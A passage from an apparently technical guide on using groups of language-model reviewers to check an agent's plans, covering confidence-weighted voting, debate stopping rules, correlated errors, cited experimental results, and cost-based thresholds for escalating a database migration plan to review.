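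Listing objections suits plans better than majority voting because a single fault can ruin a plan however many reviewers like the rest of it. If each of three reviewers independently has a 40% chance of noticing the missing comparison, at least one notices it in 78% of reviews, but a majority does so in only 35%. However, listing objections also produces more false alarms. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of raising a false objection to a sound plan, at least one does so in 49% of reviews, compared with 10% for a majority. Reviewers should therefore name the step, the condition that would fail and an observation that would settle the matter, so that a program or another agent can check each objection.

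A judge can weigh such objections in one further call. However, the designers shouldn't force a reviewer to oppose the plan; it should be free to report that it found no fault. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) tested a debate in which one agent argued for an answer, another had to argue against it, and a moderator decided. It was less accurate than an ordinary debate in seven of eight comparisons. Lin and Hooi observed that the opposing agent gave wrong answers even to questions it could have answered correctly.

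### Giving confident reviewers more weight

ReConcile weights each agent's vote by its confidence. If agent $i$ gives answer $a_i$ with stated confidence $p_i$, the group's answer is

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_i f(p_i)\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if agent $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. In other words, the answer with the largest total weight wins. The function $f$ turns confidence into weight:

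| Stated confidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to just below 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to just below 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.6 and below 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or less | 0.1 |

Chen and colleagues use this function because models' confidence scores are high for nearly everything, so small differences near the top have to count for more. But it can let one overconfident reviewer outvote two accurate ones. Suppose one reviewer approves the migration plan with confidence 0.95, and two reject it with confidence 0.75 because nothing in it compares the records. The stated confidences add up to 0.95 for approval and 1.50 for rejection. After the conversion, the totals are 0.8 for approval and 0.6 for rejection, so the faulty plan goes ahead.

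The remedy is to calibrate each reviewer's confidence against its past reviews before weighting its vote. If the first reviewer has been right only 60% of the time when it reported 0.95 confidence, its weight falls to 0.1. If the other two are right about 75% of the time, as they state, they outvote it by 0.6 to 0.1.

Weighting the votes helped only slightly in Chen and colleagues' tests, which used older models (ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2). On 100 yes-or-no questions, the weighted vote was right 79.0% of the time, an ordinary majority vote 77.1%, and the most confident agent's answer 74.7%.

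ConfMAD, Lin and Hooi's own method, also shows the agents each other's confidence during the debate. Two agents first answer independently, and the system corrects their confidence scores with a calibration model fitted on separate questions. In two further rounds, the agents take turns reading the whole discussion and giving reasons, an answer and a confidence score. The system then uses the more confident agent's answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B got 83.3% of questions right this way, compared with 78.3% when they debated without confidence scores. Llama alone got 82.0%, so most of the improvement only made up for the accuracy lost by debating without scores.

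CP-WBFT goes further and uses the number of supporters only to break ties. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, designed it for groups in which most agents may be faulty, so a majority can't be trusted. Each agent first adopts the answer of any more confident agent it can communicate with. The answer with the highest average confidence then wins. In one of their examples, a single agent with confidence 0.80 beats two with 0.40 and 0.60. In the migration case, both accurate reviewers would adopt the overconfident reviewer's approval in the first step.

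This rule depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven agents, six of them faulty, on safety judgements. When every agent could communicate with every other, stated confidence raised the agents' average accuracy only from 25.7% to 30.0%. Confidence from a classifier trained on internal activations raised it from 14.3% to 100%, so every agent adopted the sound agent's answers. But the test used only ten questions, chosen so that strong agents would do well and weak ones badly.

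### A confidence score for the group's verdict

A group also needs a score for its own decision, because the acting agent's score doesn't reflect what the reviewers found. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, calculate one from two agents that each answer before and after a single round of debate. The method first calibrates every confidence score. It then keeps an agent's later answer only if the debate raised that agent's confidence by more than a fitted amount, and otherwise goes back to the earlier answer. Finally, it combines the two remaining scores $c_1$ and $c_2$ through their log-odds:

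$$\ell_i = \ln\frac{c_i}{1-c_i}, \qquad c_{\text{agree}} = \sigma\big(w(\ell_1+\ell_2)\big), \qquad c_{\text{disagree}} = \sigma\big(w\,|\ell_1-\ell_2|\big)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns log-odds back into a probability. If the agents disagree, the system takes the more confident agent's answer. The weight $w$ is 1 if the agents' evidence is independent and lower if their evidence partly overlaps.

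Suppose two reviewers give confidences of 0.8 and 0.7. If they agree and the weight $w$ is 1, the combined score is 0.90. But they have read the same plan and each other's arguments, so this score counts some evidence twice. In Elahi and colleagues' experiments, the median fitted weight was 0.65, which lowers the score to 0.81, barely above the first reviewer's 0.8. If the reviewers disagree, the same weight gives a score of 0.59.

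Elahi and colleagues tested 30 pairs of small and mid-sized models on question answering and text labelling. They measured how accurate the remaining answers were as the system discarded the least confident ones. On this measure, the combined score beat debate by a median of 2.42 points with token probabilities and 2.16 with stated confidence, when agents debated only if they disagreed. Fitting $w$ roughly halved the calibration gap, from 0.100 to 0.055 and from 0.112 to 0.063. The method mainly improved the confidence scores, and its answers were about as accurate as those of the better single agent. The researchers' version of ConfMAD did worse than that agent on four of the five tasks, which suggests that Lin and Hooi's gains depend on the models and the task.

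To use the formulas for plans, the reviewers should all judge the same statement, such as "this plan will succeed". If they agree with a combined confidence of 0.81 that the plan will fail, its chance of success is 0.19. The formulas don't work for choosing between rival plans, because the disagreement formula requires exactly one agent to be right, and two rival plans can both succeed. The reviewers also have to judge the final version of the plan, since an amendment changes its chance of success.

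### When to stop the discussion

The simplest rule for ending a discussion is to fix the number of rounds. More rounds don't always improve accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose from 74.3% before discussion to 79.0% after two rounds, then stayed about the same in the third. Medina found that accuracy on science questions peaked at about 30 calls and then fell slightly, though he noticed this pattern only after running the experiments.

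ReConcile stops early if all the agents agree. This saves calls on easy cases, but agents can agree because they share a mistake or because one persuades the rest.

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, replaces both rules with a sequential test, a statistical method that collects evidence until it is strong enough to decide. After each round $r$, a judge model gives a score $s_r$ from 0 to 1 for how far the agents agree. Past debates show how often each score occurs when the group is ready to stop, $f_1$, and when it isn't, $f_0$. The test adds up the evidence:

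$$\Lambda_R = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \ln\frac{f_1(s_r)}{f_0(s_r)}$$

With a target error rate of 5% in each direction, the group accepts its answer when $\Lambda_R$ reaches 2.94 and gives up when it falls to −2.94. If neither happens within eight rounds, the system stops and marks the answer as a best effort. In Morandi's worked example, a score of 0.85 in the first round adds 4.71, so the group accepts its answer after that round. A first-round score of 0.20 adds −3.93, so the group gives up. With the same curves, scores of 0.60 and then 0.70 would add about 0.9 and 2.1, so the group would accept its answer after two rounds.

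Morandi tested the method with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 questions from each of two sets:

| Questions | Method | Right answers | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | One vote, no debate | 99.0% | 3 |
| | Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 |
| | Sequential test | 97.0% | 4.06 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | One vote, no debate | 94.4% | 3 |
| | Five rounds | 93.8% | 15 |
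| | Sequential test | 94.2% | 31.96 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The sequential test needed far fewer calls than five fixed rounds on arithmetic but twice as many on multiple choice, where it ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5% of questions. On multiple choice, the judge's average agreement score was 0.93 for debates that ended in a right answer and 0.95 for those that ended in a wrong one, so agreement did not indicate whether the group was right. A single vote used the least compute on both sets and was at least as accurate as the other methods.

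To build such a test for plans, a company would need records of past reviews with known outcomes. Morandi recommends 50 to 100 debates, but fitted the curves in this experiment on only 40 questions per set. At the accuracies in the table, very few debates on those questions would have ended in a wrong answer, so the curve for wrong answers is uncertain. The error rates also hold only if the rounds are independent, which they aren't when reviewers have read each other's earlier comments.

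*TRACE* (2026) lists two stopping conditions that are easier to apply. The group defers if it can't get evidence the decision depends on, and it stops if further discussion only repeats old arguments. For a plan, the second condition could mean ending the review after a round that neither raises a new objection nor resolves an old one.

### What to do after a deadlock

A system shouldn't treat a deadlock as approval. In Medina's method, the group commits to an answer when its members strongly agree and otherwise falls back on the most common answer so far. In one test on science questions, the committed answers were right 81.1% of the time and the fallback answers 41.5%. Medina's system flags every question without strong agreement for further review. Morandi suggests sending unresolved cases to a stronger model, a person or a larger group.

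Before doing any of this, the system should identify the disputed claim, because the remedy again depends on the source of the doubt. It can run a trial if the doubt is about the copying tool, or ask the company if it is about closed accounts. If the reviewers agree on the facts but not on whether the risk is acceptable, someone with authority over the database should decide. That person needs the plan, the disputed claim and the evidence on each side, which are much quicker to read than the whole discussion.

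In the meantime, the agent can make the backup and create the new tables, because neither step destroys anything. It should keep the old tables until someone resolves the dispute. Waiting does little harm in this case, but if the plan were meant to end an outage, every hour of delay would prolong the outage. The company should therefore decide in advance what happens if nobody answers.

### Counting the calls

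Suppose that three reviewers each write a draft and then discuss the plans for two rounds:

| Stage | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Independent drafts | 3 |
| First round of discussion | 3 |
| Second round of discussion | 3 |
| Judge's decision, if there is a judge | 1 |
| Rewriting the plan, if the group amends it | 1 |

A review therefore takes 9 to 11 calls. Without the independent drafts it takes 6 to 8, and if the reviewers agree after the first round, the system saves another three. Workforce0 estimates about 12 calls for its council of three models, mostly because each model writes three drafts.

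The number of calls understates the work, because reviewers in later rounds have more to read. Suppose each contribution is 1,000 tokens long. If the reviewers respond at the same time and see only the three latest contributions, they read 18,000 tokens over the six discussion calls. If they take turns and read the whole discussion, as in ConfMAD, they read 3,000 tokens in the first call, 4,000 in the second and so on up to 8,000 in the sixth, or 33,000 in total. Taking turns is also slower, because after the reviewers write their drafts in parallel, the six discussion calls run one after another instead of in two rounds of simultaneous calls.

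## When a group's verdict is better than one agent's

A review is worth the calls it takes only if it turns enough failures into successes. The repair rate, $r$, is the share of would-be failures that the review turns into successes. The damage rate, $b$, is the share of would-be successes that it turns into failures.

Of 100 plans like the migration plan, whose corrected score is 0.62, 62 succeed without review and 38 fail. If $r$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.1, review rescues 19 of the failing plans and ruins about 6 of the others, so 75 succeed. If both rates are 0.1, review rescues about 4 and ruins about 6, so 60 succeed, and the company has paid for 100 reviews that reduced the number of successes by two.

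Each rate depends on what the group notices and on what it then does. In the earlier example, each of three reviewers had a 40% chance of noticing a real fault and a 20% chance of raising a false objection. Suppose that the group successfully fixes 60% of the faulty plans it objects to, and spoils 10% of the sound ones. The decision rule then changes both rates:

| The group acts on | Repair rate | Damage rate | Successes in 100 plans |
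|---|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer's objection | 0.47 | 0.05 | 77 |
| A majority's objection | 0.21 | 0.01 | 69 |

Stopping a doomed plan may prevent harm, but it doesn't count as a repair, because the migration still hasn't happened. Stopping a sound plan counts as damage.

Most published tests report only the accuracy before and after a discussion, not how often the discussion corrected wrong answers or changed right answers to wrong ones. A net gain of 2 correct answers in 100 could mean that the discussion corrected 2 answers and made none wrong, or that it corrected 20 and made 18 wrong.

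### What independent votes add

The classic argument for asking several reviewers is the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. Suppose that each of three reviewers correctly judges whether a plan will succeed 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

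Larger groups do better still, but only if the individual reviewers are right more than half the time:

| Each reviewer's accuracy | 1 reviewer | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 7 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The last row applies to plans with a well-hidden fault. Reviewers who are right about most plans may still overlook the missing comparison of records more often than they notice it, and on such plans a larger group's majority vote is more likely to be wrong.

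According to the literature review in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), the accuracy of the majority approaches certainty as the group grows, even if some reviewers are better than others, provided that votes are independent and average accuracy is above one half. But a small group can be less accurate than its best member. If one reviewer is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, their majority is right only 79% of the time, so the company would do better to ask the first reviewer alone.

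### When three votes count as one

Independence is the condition that language models are most likely to break. Suppose each of three reviewers is right 70% of the time, both in the share $\rho$ of cases where they all make the same judgement and in the rest, where they judge independently. The correlation between any two votes is then $\rho$, and the majority's accuracy is $0.784 - 0.084\rho$. This falls to 0.742 when $\rho = 0.5$ and to 0.70, the same as for one reviewer, when $\rho = 1$.

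A standard formula from survey statistics converts $n$ correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between reviewers' votes is 0.5, three votes are equivalent to 1.5 independent votes, and seven are equivalent to 1.75. Adding more reviewers never brings the total above two.

The correlation also determines how much a unanimous approval should raise confidence in a plan. Lin and colleagues point out that the log-odds from separate votes add up only if the votes are independent given the truth. Each independent approval by a reviewer who is right 70% of the time, on good and bad plans alike, multiplies the odds of success by 0.7/0.3. Three such approvals would raise the migration plan's chance of success from 0.62 to 0.95, well above the company's threshold of 0.8. If all three repeat one judgement, the chance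 rises only to 0.79, which is still below the threshold.

Reviewers can make the same errors even without communicating. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that a model answering the same multiple-choice question repeatedly can choose the same plausible wrong option every time. Different models can also share errors. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, all three models predicted success on tasks that mostly failed.

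Discussion can then strengthen the correlation between agents' errors. *Agents Catching Agents* (2026) tested this on medical questions by showing an agent the answers of scripted peers. When one peer gave an arbitrary wrong answer, the agent adopted it in none of 20 cases. When two peers gave the same wrong answer, the agent adopted it in 15 of 40 cases, although it never chose that answer when answering alone. The peers gave no arguments, so the agent was responding to their agreement. Agents also adopted wrong answers more often when they were stated confidently (42% of 100 cases) than when they were hedged (14%). Telling agents they were free to dissent cut adoption to about a fifth.

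*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared the changes agents made to their answers in debate with those they made when reconsidering alone. The researchers could recover 48.5–65.4% of the changes in debate before the agent had written any reasoning, compared with 12.6–35.4% of the changes made alone. Many agents therefore seem to have settled on a new answer as soon as they had read their peers' messages, and the explanations they wrote afterwards are poor evidence that they checked it independently. As the debates went on, the groups moved towards a single effective vote and made more unanimous errors.

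### Comparing the vote with and without discussion

One way to detect copied agreement is to find out how the same agents would have voted without talking. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the AM-Bench team) does this with a method called CAGE-CAL. For each question, the method runs the agents once with communication and once without. It then represents each run as a graph, a network whose points are the agents. The links record which agents could read each other's messages and how often each pair had been right or wrong together on similar questions. The graph also marks groups of agents that share a model family, a role or an answer.

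A neural network condenses the graph with communication into a list of numbers $h^T$ and the graph without communication into $h^0$. The calibrator receives both lists and their difference, $h^T - h^0$, which represents what communication changed. It learns from past questions with known answers to turn these inputs into a probability that the group's answer is right.

Suppose two reviewers reject the migration plan and one approves it when they work separately, but all three approve it after talking. The share of votes for approval is 100%, the same as if all three had approved it from the start, but CAGE-CAL can give the two cases different scores. Lin and colleagues describe a simpler form of the idea, in which the system discounts every vote that would have been different without peers' messages. CAGE-CAL instead adjusts the confidence in the group's answer as a whole.

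The correction has to raise confidence in some cases and lower it in others. When agents answered arithmetic questions separately, their errors were spread over many different answers, so the winning answer's accuracy was higher than its share of the votes. When agents passed messages along a chain on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the winning answer's accuracy was lower than its share. Across five sets of questions and five patterns of communication, the winning share had a calibration gap of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.73. Ordinary recalibration lowered the gap to about 0.07 but left the ranking unchanged. Huang and colleagues report that CAGE-CAL ranked answers better, with a calibration gap similar to other methods'.

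All of these questions had one right answer, and CAGE-CAL needs many labelled examples. But a company can apply the basic comparison to plans with almost no extra work. If reviewers record their verdicts before reading each other's comments, those verdicts serve as the vote without communication. A reviewer that later switches to approval should name the fact that changed its verdict.

### Two theories of debate

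Debate might still be worthwhile if it made each reviewer more accurate. Two mathematical results from 2025 seem to disagree about whether it does.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi et al., 2025) models agents that update their beliefs by counting their peers' answers. Each agent starts with a count of imaginary past observations for each option, and each option's share of the total is the probability the agent gives it. The agent picks its answer at random using those probabilities. Every agent then sees all the answers and, for each one, adds one to the count for that option. The paper's result assumes that the agents start with the same beliefs and see the same answers.

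Suppose that three reviewers each start with ten observations, six for the right verdict and four for the wrong one, so their belief in the right verdict is 0.6. On average, 1.8 of the three answers are right. The average belief after one round is therefore

$$\frac{6 + 1.8}{10 + 3} = 0.6$$

In one debate, the belief might rise to 0.69 if all three answers are right, or fall to 0.46 if all are wrong. But its average stays the same in this round and every later one, a property that makes it what mathematicians call a martingale. In this model, a vote can still be more accurate than a single agent, but debating first doesn't make each voter more accurate. If the debate also makes the votes more correlated, the majority becomes less accurate than it would have been without the debate.

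Choi and colleagues' experiments partly fit the theory, which predicts that debate doesn't change accuracy on average. They measured the average accuracy of debating agents built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Between the first round and the fifth, accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less on four of seven question sets. The theory doesn't explain the drops on the other three, from 54.0% to 49.4% on arithmetic, from 77.4% to 72.9% on word problems and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic.

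Hu and colleagues (2025), whose argument Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) restate in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, assume that agents respond to the content of messages. Behind every response lies a concept $\theta$, such as "this plan loses records" or "this plan is safe". Once the concept is fixed, an agent's next response doesn't depend further on the question or the discussion. Having read the question $x$ and the responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$, an agent weighs each concept by

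$$P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

The result also assumes that at least one agent's first response fits the true concept better than any other concept. Expected accuracy in the next round is higher with such a response than without one. Under some further conditions, the debate is more likely to reach the right answer than a majority vote taken at the start.

In the migration case, suppose that a reviewer who has read the plan thinks it has a 20% chance of losing records. Two peers write that the plan looks fine, a comment that is only slightly more likely about a safe plan (0.6) than about a faulty one (0.5). The third explains that customers can change their details during the copying and that no step compares the records afterwards. Such an explanation is 30 times as likely if the plan is faulty. The odds of a fault become

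$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \Big(\frac{0.5}{0.6}\Big)^2 \times 30 \approx 5.2$$

or a probability of 0.84. One specific objection has outweighed two vague approvals, whereas a majority vote would have let the plan through.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the effect of a message. In Choi and colleagues' model, every answer counts as one observation, however good the reasoning behind it. Hu and colleagues' model allows a good argument to outweigh several opinions. Yoa and colleagues reconcile the results this way and conclude that debate is worth starting only when one agent is likely to contribute something the others lack.

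However, Hu and colleagues' result depends largely on their assumption of a good first response. By the same formula, a vivid but false objection would move a group towards the wrong verdict. Debate then helps only if true arguments are usually more convincing than false ones, which is hard to guarantee among models that adopt an answer because two peers gave it.

### Diverse answers and useful confidence

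Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, start from Choi and colleagues' model and try to avoid its conclusion in two ways. First, they make the initial answers more varied by sampling more than they need and picking a set with as many different ones as possible, which makes it more likely that at least one is right. Second, they let confidence affect how much an answer counts by training agents to state a confidence from 0 to 10 that matches their accuracy, and to take other agents' confidence into account.

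In the earlier example, confidence helps when the agents with right answers are more confident. If each of their answers counts as 1.5 observations, the average belief in the right verdict rises from 0.60 to 0.62 after one round. If the agents with wrong answers are overconfident and their answers count as 1.5 instead, the average falls to 0.58.

Variety can also make a group's verdict worse. If eight of ten sampled answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, three answers picked at random include 2.4 right ones on average, while the most varied three include one right answer and both wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues assume in their proof that more distinct answers never lower the chance of success, which is false in cases like this if the agents simply count answers.

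In their tests on six sets of reasoning questions, both changes did better than ordinary debate and majority voting. Debate also helped more on harder sets, where agents' first answers differed more. This is mildly encouraging for escalation, since the plans that go to a group should be harder than average.

### Controlled comparisons of groups

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) varied only the rule for reaching a decision. Three agents with different expert roles, all running on Llama 3 8B, discussed questions from six sets. Under the voting rules, they discussed for at least three rounds and then chose among the proposed answers. Under the consensus rules, they revised a shared answer until enough of them agreed. The table compares the averages for each family of rules with the results of one agent that reasoned step by step.

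| Questions | One agent | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (several-step reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. The support for voting on reasoning tasks is uneven, since its advantage was 26.4 points on the mysteries, 13.1 on reading and only 0.2 on StrategyQA. The voting groups did no better than the single agent on any of the three knowledge sets. Adding agents slightly raised accuracy on StrategyQA, while adding rounds of discussion slightly lowered it.

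Two smaller results are closer to plan review. Approval voting, which lets agents approve as many answers as they like, failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases, because agents often approved everything. Reviewers who only have to say whether a plan is acceptable may be just as lenient. Consensus did better than voting on reading questions whose answer wasn't in the text, especially when all three agents had to agree. Groups that must agree may therefore be better at recognising that no proposed answer is good enough, though nobody has shown that this applies to rejecting plans.

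In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave agents logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies can do either. The agents had to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. These puzzles resemble plans in one respect, since an error about one character can spoil the reasoning about the rest. The researchers varied team size, the mix of models, whether confidence scores were visible, the order and length of the discussion, and the puzzles' difficulty, with 100 puzzles in each condition.

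The strength of the individual models and the diversity of the team mattered most. Showing confidence scores or changing the order of discussion helped little. Pressure from the majority discouraged agents from correcting errors independently, but effective teams could overturn a wrong consensus. A company choosing reviewers should therefore spend money on a strong, different model before spending it on more elaborate discussion rules.

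*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* examines where such groups go wrong. Its researchers ran 7,300 tasks in areas such as medicine, finance and programming, and studied the 3,211 debates that went beyond one round and ended in a wrong answer. They compared these with 500 debates that ended well:

| Problem in the debate | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
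| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreement reached too early | 20% | 71% |
| A wrong view of the problem that persisted | 8% | 60% |
| Failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |

Successful groups made reasoning errors as often as failed ones, but they corrected more of them. Part of the difference in corrections is true by definition, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has failed to correct something. The equal error rates are more informative because they don't follow from the definitions.

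The same study changed one feature of the groups at a time. Going from three to seven agents didn't significantly reduce failures. The larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Giving agents a way to look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Teams built on one model had fewer communication problems than mixed teams but recovered from errors less often. If these results hold for plans, giving three reviewers access to the database documentation will help more than adding four reviewers who have only the text of the plan.

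### Groups on planning tasks

Evidence from planning tasks is much scarcer, and most of it concerns groups that do the work together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group on six practical tests. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer the newest. Single agents and groups had the same tools and total budget. The table shows success rates averaged over the models.

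| Test | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

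PlanCraft depends most on doing steps in the right order, and every kind of group did far worse on it than one agent. In a typical case, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients into place and made the item. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the item, although only the third job was necessary. Their messages to each other used up a budget that the single agent could use for the task. Financial analysis is easier to divide, because one agent can study company filings while another follows the news and a third combines their findings.

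These results don't show that reviewing a plan is harmful. Kim and colleagues' groups divided up the work of carrying out the task, whereas in escalation one agent still carries out the plan after the others have read it. The groups also shared a fixed budget, while escalation uses extra calls. In the group with the worst result on PlanCraft, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without any vote or check.

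Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 260 combinations of model, test and type of group. It suggests that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is consistent with a group having fewer failures to repair and more successes to spoil as the single agent improves. But the 45% figure is a poor guide to an individual plan, because it describes average success on a whole test. The best group also still did slightly better than a single agent on WorkBench, where the single agent succeeded on 63% of tasks, and the statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results it hadn't been fitted to.

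The contrast between Minecraft and finance suggests how to divide a review among three agents. One could check the date format in the documentation, another could look through logs of earlier overnight copies, and a third could search the company's policies for rules on keeping old data. This would be more useful than having all three reread the same five steps, because each would have evidence that the others lack. Someone would still have to read the whole plan.

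### Which doubtful plans a group can repair

Whether similar models can repair a plan depends on why it is likely to fail, so a low score alone is not enough to tell whether escalating the plan for review would help.

Two kinds of plan can both have a true success rate of 0.62. With the first kind, the agent makes random slips that another attempt at the same task would often avoid. If three reviewers each have an independent 62% chance of judging such a plan's key decision correctly, their majority is right 68% of the time. With the second kind, the underlying model gets the same 62% of decisions right and the same 38% wrong on every attempt. A majority of reviewers running on that model is right 62% of the time, whether there are three of them or 300. A confidence score of 0.62 is perfectly calibrated for both kinds, so it doesn't show which kind a plan is.

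Yoa and colleagues state what has to be true for selective debate to pay off. In their method, a leading agent answers alone and consults peers only when its word probabilities show doubt. The gain in accuracy is then at least

$$P(\text{doubt}) \times \varrho \times \delta$$

where $\varrho$ is the chance that a consulted peer offers a strongly correct response in the doubtful cases, and $\delta$ is how much such a response improves the leader's accuracy. If 30% of cases are doubtful, $\varrho$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.2, the gain is three points. If the peers share the leader's blind spots and $\varrho$ is only 0.1, it is 0.6 points. The formula also assumes that the debate does no harm when no peer has a strongly correct response. The studies of conformity give reason to doubt that assumption.

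Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld results give a rough idea of $r$ for written plans, although they come from GPT-4. When an exact checker chose among 15 attempts, the success rate rose from 40% to 68%. This amounts to repairing about 28 of every 60 failures, a repair rate of 0.47. A vote among the same attempts raised the success rate by only 2 points. With a rule checker, a test database or reliable documentation, a group of similar models may be able to repair many plans that discussion alone could not.

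A company can measure both rates on its own escalated plans by running the original and the reviewed version of each on duplicate databases. Suppose that it does this for 40 plans:

| | Reviewed version succeeds | Reviewed version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original succeeds | 23 | 2 |
| Original fails | 6 | 9 |

The repair rate is 6/15, or 0.40, and the damage rate is 2/25, or 0.08. With so few failures, the 95% interval for the repair rate runs from about 0.20 to 0.64. The rates apply only to plans with similarly low scores, so the company shouldn't use them to predict how a review would affect plans it now lets through.

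The trial also needs a third version of each plan, revised by the original agent alone with the same number of calls and the same access to documents as the group. *Who Convinced Whom?* recommends this kind of comparison for debates in general. If the lone agent repairs five of the 15 failing plans and damages no more plans than the group does, the other reviewers have added one successful migration in 40.

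## Setting the threshold from costs and benefits

The company set its threshold at 0.8 without working out whether that number made sense. The right threshold depends on the cost of a failed plan, the cost of a review, and the group's repair and damage rates.

Let $p$ be the chance that the plan succeeds if the agent carries it out alone, $L$ the loss if it fails, and $C$ the cost of a review, including the delay. With a repair rate of $r$ and a damage rate of $b$, review changes the chance of success by $r(1-p) - bp$. It pays when

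$$L\,\big[r(1-p) - bp\big] > C, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < \frac{r - C/L}{r + b}$$

The fraction on the right is the threshold. It is a derivation, not an experimental finding, and it rests on several simplifying assumptions:

- The score $p$ is the true chance of success.
- Every failure costs $L$, with or without a review.
- The repair and damage rates are the same for every plan.
- The only choices are to run the plan at once or to run whatever the group returns.
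- The company decides once, before the run, and never runs short of reviewers.
- Only the average loss matters, so one loss of $20,000 is as bad as a hundred losses of $200.

### How the threshold moves with the stakes

Correction against past outcomes gave the migration plan a score of 0.62. Suppose that the repair rate is 0.40, the damage rate is 0.05 and a review costs $3. Review then raises the chance of success to

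$$0.62 + 0.40 \times 0.38 - 0.05 \times 0.62 \approx 0.74$$

If a failed migration costs $200, this improvement is worth about $24, and the threshold is $(0.40 - 0.015)/0.45$, or about 0.86. The plan should go to the group. If a failure costs only $5, the improvement is worth about 60 cents and the threshold is below zero. Even for a plan that is certain to fail, a 40% chance of repair is worth only $2, which is less than the review costs, so no plan is worth reviewing.

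| Loss if the plan fails | Threshold with a damage rate of 0.05 | Threshold with a damage rate of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | Never review | Never review |
| $20 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| $75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| $200 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| $10,000 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

No single threshold, such as 0.7, suits all of these plans. With a damage rate of 0.05, the company's threshold of 0.8 is right for plans whose failure costs $75, and 0.7 for plans whose failure costs about $35. An accurate estimate of the loss matters most when the loss is small. A rough estimate is good enough for losses between $200 and $10,000, because the threshold barely changes over that range.

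The threshold never exceeds $r/(r+b)$, which is 0.89 at the lower damage rate. Above that score, reviews spoil more plans than they repair, so the company shouldn't use them even if they are free.

The damage rate is harder to estimate than the costs. In the earlier trial of 40 plans on duplicate databases, the group spoiled 2 of 25 sound plans, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.25 for the damage rate. Damage rates of 0.05 and 0.20 are both consistent with that result, so the company can't use the trial to decide whether its threshold should be 0.86 or 0.64.

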